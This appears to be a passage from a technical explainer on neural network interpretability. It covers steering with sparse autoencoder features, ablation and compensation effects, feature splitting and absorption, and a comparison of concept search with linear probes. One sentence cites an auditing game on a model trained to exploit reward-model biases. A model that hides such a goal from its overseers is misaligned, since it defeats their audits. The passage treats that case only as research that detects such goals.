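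Arad and colleagues then steered the models with features whose output scores were above different thresholds, and counted how many of the listed tokens appeared in each text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 with no threshold and 1.1 to 1.4 with a threshold of 0.9. Randomly selecting the same number of features did not significantly improve the average. The increase is partly expected, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

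AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a more independent test. A language model rates each text on whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that needs training examples for each concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
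|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the figures AxBench first reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the scores rose by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The benchmark paired each concept with one feature, so filtering out features also removed concepts, and the remaining concepts may be easier than those used to score LoRA and prompting. The result still supports checking a hit's output score before steering with it, since the check takes only one run of the model.

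Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later found less need for the filter. They chose features of the same model using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with a tag such as "baseball", and strongly penalised activity on posts without it. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA on AxBench. Removing the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly.

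This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' view that activations are of little use for choosing features to steer with. The findings may differ because the two studies used activations differently. A feature that is active throughout a post about baseball probably represents its topic, while a feature that peaks on the token "primary" may only detect a word. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, which AxBench had not done. They still call steering a form of controlled damage and consider it less useful in products than prompting, but they value it as a check that a label isn't an accident of one dataset.

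*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best selection method. Features whose directions lie close to a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well, which is another reason to test more than the top hit. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can also control where the model attends without matching any recognisable token in the input or output. Both of Arad and colleagues' scores depend on a list of tokens, so neither would detect such a feature.

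### Effects that change with the context

A successful test in one context doesn't guarantee the same effect in others. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features in many different contexts and recorded how each removal changed the logits of all tokens. They then measured how similar the directions of these changes were, using several measures, including the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. The SemanticLens clarity score uses the same calculation, but on a feature's examples instead of its effects.

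Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, but usually along several directions. Features that help the model copy from the prompt or apply a rule from it mostly had scattered effects. This makes sense because a feature that helps copy a word should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another.

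Averaging over contexts can hide a feature's effect. If removing a feature lowers the logit of a word by 2 in half of the prompts and raises it by 2 in the other half, the average change is zero. The user should look at the size of the change in each context as well as the average. The user should also choose test prompts that resemble the situation in question, because a feature that makes a model write insults in stories may do nothing in a customer-service chat.

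### Backup components

An ablation can also mislead when other components make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce backup components. A user who removes a component and sees little change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

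Ahmad and colleagues argue that the supposed backups are already at work before the removal. They studied how four language models judge short statements as true or false, measuring the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect. Other components, which the researchers call counterweights, counteracted these core neurons in the intact model, and weakening the core neurons also weakened this opposing effect.

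For a component $r$, they describe this as a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the component's contribution to the correct answer, $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma_r$.

Suppose the core adds 4 to the gap, a counterweight with $\gamma_r=-1$ subtracts 1, and everything else adds 2, so the gap is 5. A dose of 0 removes the core's signal, and the counterweight then contributes nothing, so the gap falls to 2. The ablation lowers the gap by only 3, although the core was contributing 4. At a dose of −1, the core subtracts 4 and the counterweight adds 1, so the counterweight looks like a backup that has just switched on.

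Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably: 52 acted as counterweights and 16 acted in the same direction as the core. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It doesn't rule one out in general, because the researchers studied a narrow task, chose components whose directions matched words for truth or falsehood, and found that the results followed a straight line only within the range of natural activations.

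An ablation can understate a component's importance. If a hit has high relevance but removing it changes little, the user can remove it together with other components that match the concept. A much larger effect from the joint removal suggests that the components duplicate one another. Measuring the other components' contributions before and after the hit is removed shows whether some of them had been counteracting it. It also helps to check the final output instead of the next layer. Baker notes that in image generators, later blocks and the text prompt can restore a concept that an edit has removed.

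Compensation of this kind requires later layers, so it is an unlikely explanation for the failed pruning in the melanoma network, where the 40 neurons were in the penultimate layer. The remaining neurons in that layer more likely carried the same information all along. If later components compensate, the user should measure what they do during the ablation. If other neurons in the same layer carry the same information, the user should examine hits further down the search results.

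## When a search finds nothing

Dreyer and colleagues sorted the ResNet50v2 neurons that matter for "ox" into groups, including work (such as ploughing), physical attributes (such as horns) and breeds (such as water buffalo). No neuron matched Angus or Hereford, two common breeds of beef cattle. The researchers treat this as a gap in the network's knowledge and suggest that more training data could improve its performance.

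If a search for Angus or Hereford cattle finds nothing in ResNet50v2, the model may not have learned to recognize these breeds. ImageNet has a category for water buffalo but none for Angus or Hereford cattle, so training didn't require the model to tell the two breeds apart. But the same empty result could come from the index, the embedding model or the threshold, or from a concept that no single neuron represents.

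The suggestion about training data needs separate evidence. A network without an Angus neuron may still recognise an Angus as an ox from its muzzle and build. Comparing the network's accuracy on Angus pictures with its accuracy on other cattle would show whether more data is likely to help.

### How a search can miss an existing component

The index may contain too few pictures of the breed. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per category. Suppose three of the 50 ox pictures show Herefords and no other category has any. A neuron that responded perfectly to Herefords would have only those three Hereford pictures among its 30 concept examples. In the simplified calculation used earlier for mixed examples, its similarity to "Hereford" would fall from 1 to 0.11. With no Herefords in the dataset, it would fall to zero.

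ImageNet's training set is about 26 times as large as its validation set. If the share of Herefords were the same, the training set would have about 77, enough to fill all 30 places. So rebuilding the index from the training pictures would be a reasonable test, though it would take about 26 times as many runs of the network.

The embedding model may also represent the words badly. Angus is a man's name and Hereford is an English city, so "Angus cattle" and "Hereford cattle" are safer queries than the names alone. Even when the query is unambiguous, CLIP's training data may have included too few captioned pictures of a breed for the model to distinguish it from other cattle.

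A threshold can also make a search miss a component. Dreyer and colleagues' standard list of labels includes "palm" and "tree", yet their palm tree neuron matched no label better than the empty prompt. The standard list has no cattle breeds, so the ox analysis must have used a different or longer one. If that list also included "palm" and "tree", the program failed to match a neuron to a concept on the list, and the same could have happened with the breeds.

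The finding also came from labelling, which would miss a Hereford neuron if the label "cow" fitted it slightly better. Searching directly for "Hereford cattle" would avoid this.

A search sometimes finds nothing because the query is narrower than the component. On Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 26 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B promotes the tokens "steer", "bull" and "Angus", as well as "Lim", "Hol", "Sim" and "Char", which are probably the beginnings of Limousin, Holstein, Simmental and Charolais. The feature seems to concern cattle in general, so a search for "Angus" could miss it if its label mentions only cattle. Repeating the search with a broader query, such as "cattle", takes seconds.

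### Concepts spread over many components

A network can also represent a concept without having a component for it. Net2Vec, a method from 2018, weighted every neuron by how useful it was for detecting a given concept. According to Dreyer and colleagues' summary of the results, most concepts needed several neurons, and neurons often contributed to more than one.

A simple calculation shows how a search for single neurons can fail in this case. Suppose that each of $n$ neurons is slightly more active on Herefords than on other cattle, by $d$ standard deviations, and that their activations otherwise vary independently and follow normal distributions. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the sum of their activations separates the two groups with

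$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt n}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

With $d=0.4$, a single neuron has an AUC of 0.61, which is little better than guessing. Twenty-five such neurons together have an AUC of 0.92. The layer contains the information, but the best single neurons would look like false matches.

The neutrino model mentioned at the start is a real example. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* reports that the probe predicting the error in the reconstructed angle could combine all 256 dimensions of the model's representation. Linear probes also recovered information about event shape, although no single feature passed the tests for it. A feature can fail these tests and still be weakly related to the concept, so the results suggest that the information is spread out, not that the autoencoder lost it.

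### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders can lose a concept in other ways, because their training favors using few features at a time. One way is feature splitting, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with punctuation. A small autoencoder may have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general.

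Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. One feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". A classifier using both features recognised tokens starting with either form much better than a classifier using only one.

Splitting does little harm to a text search if the labels of the narrower features mention the broader concept. It does more harm to a search that counts how often each feature is active. The study of personality traits described earlier kept only features that were active on more than 20% of the sentences on at least one side. If an autoencoder had split a trait evenly into five features, each active on a different fifth of the sentences with the trait and on no other sentences, the study would have discarded all five.

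Using a larger autoencoder doesn't reliably solve this problem. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when the number of features doubles, only about a third of the larger autoencoder's features represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller autoencoder, but with fewer features active at a time.

### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature still exists, but it stops responding to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 seemed to respond to tokens starting with "S". It had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not respond to the token "short". Feature 1085 responded to "short" in its various spellings.

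To test whether feature 1085 had replaced the main feature on "short", the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise tokens starting with "S" and compared its direction with those of the two features. Feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

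The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose that $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", and that they are perpendicular and have length 1. The activations for "short" are then $s+w$, and an autoencoder can rebuild them exactly in two ways:

$$1\cdot s+1\cdot w \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt2\cdot\frac{s+w}{\sqrt2}$$

The first way uses two features with a total activation of 2, while the second uses one feature with an activation of 1.41. Training penalises either the number of active features or their total activation, and the penalty is lower for the second way in both cases. The second way works only if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". Otherwise, the autoencoder would add $s$ twice.

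Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The trained autoencoder's general feature never activated when the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected. A search that requires activity on every positive prompt could easily discard such a feature.

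To measure absorption in real models, the researchers looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a token as absorbed if removing one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than removing any of the rest, and if that feature's direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The rate is

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly as positive}}$$

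Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose with the number of features and with sparsity. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where several features together absorb the concept or where the main feature is weakly active. These results all concern first letters, so the rates for concepts such as deception could be quite different.

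Searching a smaller autoencoder for the same layer can help. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. With 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

Their proposed solution, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested sets of features, and each set has to rebuild the input without help from the features outside it. The smallest set therefore has to keep general features. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, this design did best on absorption, and all the other designs did better than the older ReLU type. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on GPT-2 that Matryoshka autoencoders split and absorb features less than a standard design. The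 paper's own design, which arranges features in a tree, also does so. Matching pursuit, another design for capturing hierarchies, split and absorbed features more than the standard one.

### Concepts the autoencoder never learned

Some concepts have no feature at all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) states that autoencoders for language models always have fewer features than the model has concepts to represent. This is a plausible assumption, but nobody knows the true number of concepts. The benchmark imitates the situation with 16,384 known features and recommends testing autoencoders with 4,096. Such an autoencoder can have separate features for at most a quarter of the known ones, and rare ones are the most likely to be left out. The autoencoder in Anthropic's auditing game may be an example, since it had features for individual habits but none for reward-model bias.

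The search may also cover the wrong layer. Baker notes that some objects in the ESSI experiments may not have been present in every layer, and that ESSI has no method for choosing a layer. An empty result for one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### The order of checks

The following checks start with the ones that take the least work:

1. **Run a positive control.** Search for something that the network almost certainly represents and that the dataset contains, such as "water buffalo". If this also finds nothing, the index or the code probably has a fault.
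2. **Search with pictures.** Use cropped pictures of several Herefords as the query, and subtract the scores for pictures of other cattle. If this finds a component that the text query missed, the embedding model probably represents the word badly.
3. **Try a second embedding model.** This means embedding all the crops again, but if the program saved them, it doesn't have to run the network again.
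4. **Collect new data that contains the concept.** Run pictures of Herefords and of other cattle through the network, and measure how well each component separates them.
5. **Train a linear probe on the whole layer,** using the same pictures.

The positive control should be about as specific as the original query. Finding "animal" shows that the program works, but not that it can find a breed.

In the fourth check, part of the best component's AUC will be due to chance, because that component is picked from thousands. With 200 pictures of Herefords and 200 of other cattle, the best of 3,840 components unrelated to the breed would have an AUC of about 0.60. The user should therefore choose the component using half of the pictures and measure its AUC on the other half.

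The probe needs even more care. The last layer of ResNet50v2 has 2,048 neurons, so a linear classifier can usually separate 400 training pictures perfectly even if the labels are random. The probe should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on pictures it wasn't trained on. The comparison pictures should also include animals with similar colours. Otherwise, a probe for Angus cattle may only detect the colour black, which it could probably do even in a network with random weights.

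The test pictures should show the breed in settings missing from the training pictures, such as a barn if most training pictures show fields. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

The last two checks together narrow down the cause:

| Best single component on new pictures | Linear probe on the layer | Likely explanation |
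|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The component exists, and the search missed it because of the index, the embedding model or the threshold |
| Poor | Good | The concept is spread over several components, or the autoencoder split, absorbed or never learned it |
| Poor | Poor | The layer probably doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read |
| Good | Poor | The probe has a fault or too little training data, since it could have used that component alone |

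Only the third row supports Dreyer and colleagues' interpretation, and only if the other layers give the same result. The paper reports neither check for Angus or Hereford cattle.

If the probe detects a concept but no single sparse-autoencoder feature does, the user can test how many features the concept needs. Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on one feature, then two, and so on up to 15. They treated an increase of more than 0.03 in the F1 score as a sign that the concept was split across features. Adding a second feature raised the score for the letter "L" but hardly changed it for "N". If the score stays well below the probe's even as features are added, the autoencoder has probably lost some of the information.

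A probe can also show whether a list of hits is complete. Baker's probe reads the layer's activations directly, so it can detect an object through features that the search didn't select. If the probe still detects Herefords after the user has removed every hit, other components must also represent the concept.

### Why not train a probe from the start?

Someone who can already name a concept and collect examples of it could skip the search and train a probe instead. A probe uses the whole layer, so it is much less affected when a concept is split across several components, and it doesn't require guessing which words an embedding model understands. Chanin and colleagues found that a linear probe identified first letters better than any autoencoder's best feature in every layer they tested.

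Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise two larger comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on the features of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts in artificial texts. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, beat the autoencoder.

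Peng and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can only lose information about the input. But the restriction to single features matters too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that, for a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder on a benchmark of 113 datasets, the best single feature averaged 76.3% accuracy and five features averaged 80.0%. Changing the random seed moved these averages by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is not noise. Chanin also points out that a concept need not correspond to one feature, since "is the letter L" may mean "is a capital L or a lowercase l".

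In vision models, an autoencoder's features taken together can keep most of the useful information. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained linear probes to sort pictures into 100 categories, using either a model's own activations or all the features of an autoencoder. Every probe for BLIP was more than 90% accurate, as were 18 of the 19 for DINOv3. Results for CLIP were weaker. The categories were ordinary objects, and rarer concepts may not be preserved as well, but the results suggest that a large part of the problem is expecting a single feature to represent a concept.

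Peng and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, and less so for acting on known ones. In one of their examples, researchers who wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines trained an autoencoder on headline embeddings, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. They used the labels as hypotheses, and more of these were statistically significant than hypotheses from methods without an autoencoder. When a feature is used as a detector, every case it misses is an error. An unreliable feature does less damage when it only suggests a hypothesis, because researchers can test the hypothesis by labeling the headlines directly.

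A text query starts from a known concept, so by this argument a probe is usually the better choice. The position paper is less absolute than its title suggests. It also cites SAeUron and the work on selecting features for steering as signs that autoencoders are getting better at handling known concepts. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is also less sharp in component search, because a query for a known concept can return something unexpected. The search for "person" led to neurons for headscarves and dark skin, whereas a probe for people would have combined these into a single answer.

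Search also needs no labelled examples. The audit of 26 ImageNet categories used about 15 descriptions per category, or about 390 in all. With an index, the researchers needed only the text of each description, whereas probes would have required labelled pictures for each one. It makes sense to use search to screen many concepts, and to train probes for the few where a wrong "no" would do serious harm. This assumes that an index is available or easy to build. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) notes that training sparse autoencoders at scale takes so many resources that few are public. For a model without one, a probe may be quicker.

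The index also contains components that nobody searched for. ResNet50v2's unlabelled watermark neuron was highly relevant for "Lakeland Terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe" as well as for "ox". Someone training a probe would have had to suspect watermarks first, and the probe would not have listed those categories. Looking through the unlabelled components that matter most for an output is therefore worthwhile even when every query has found nothing.
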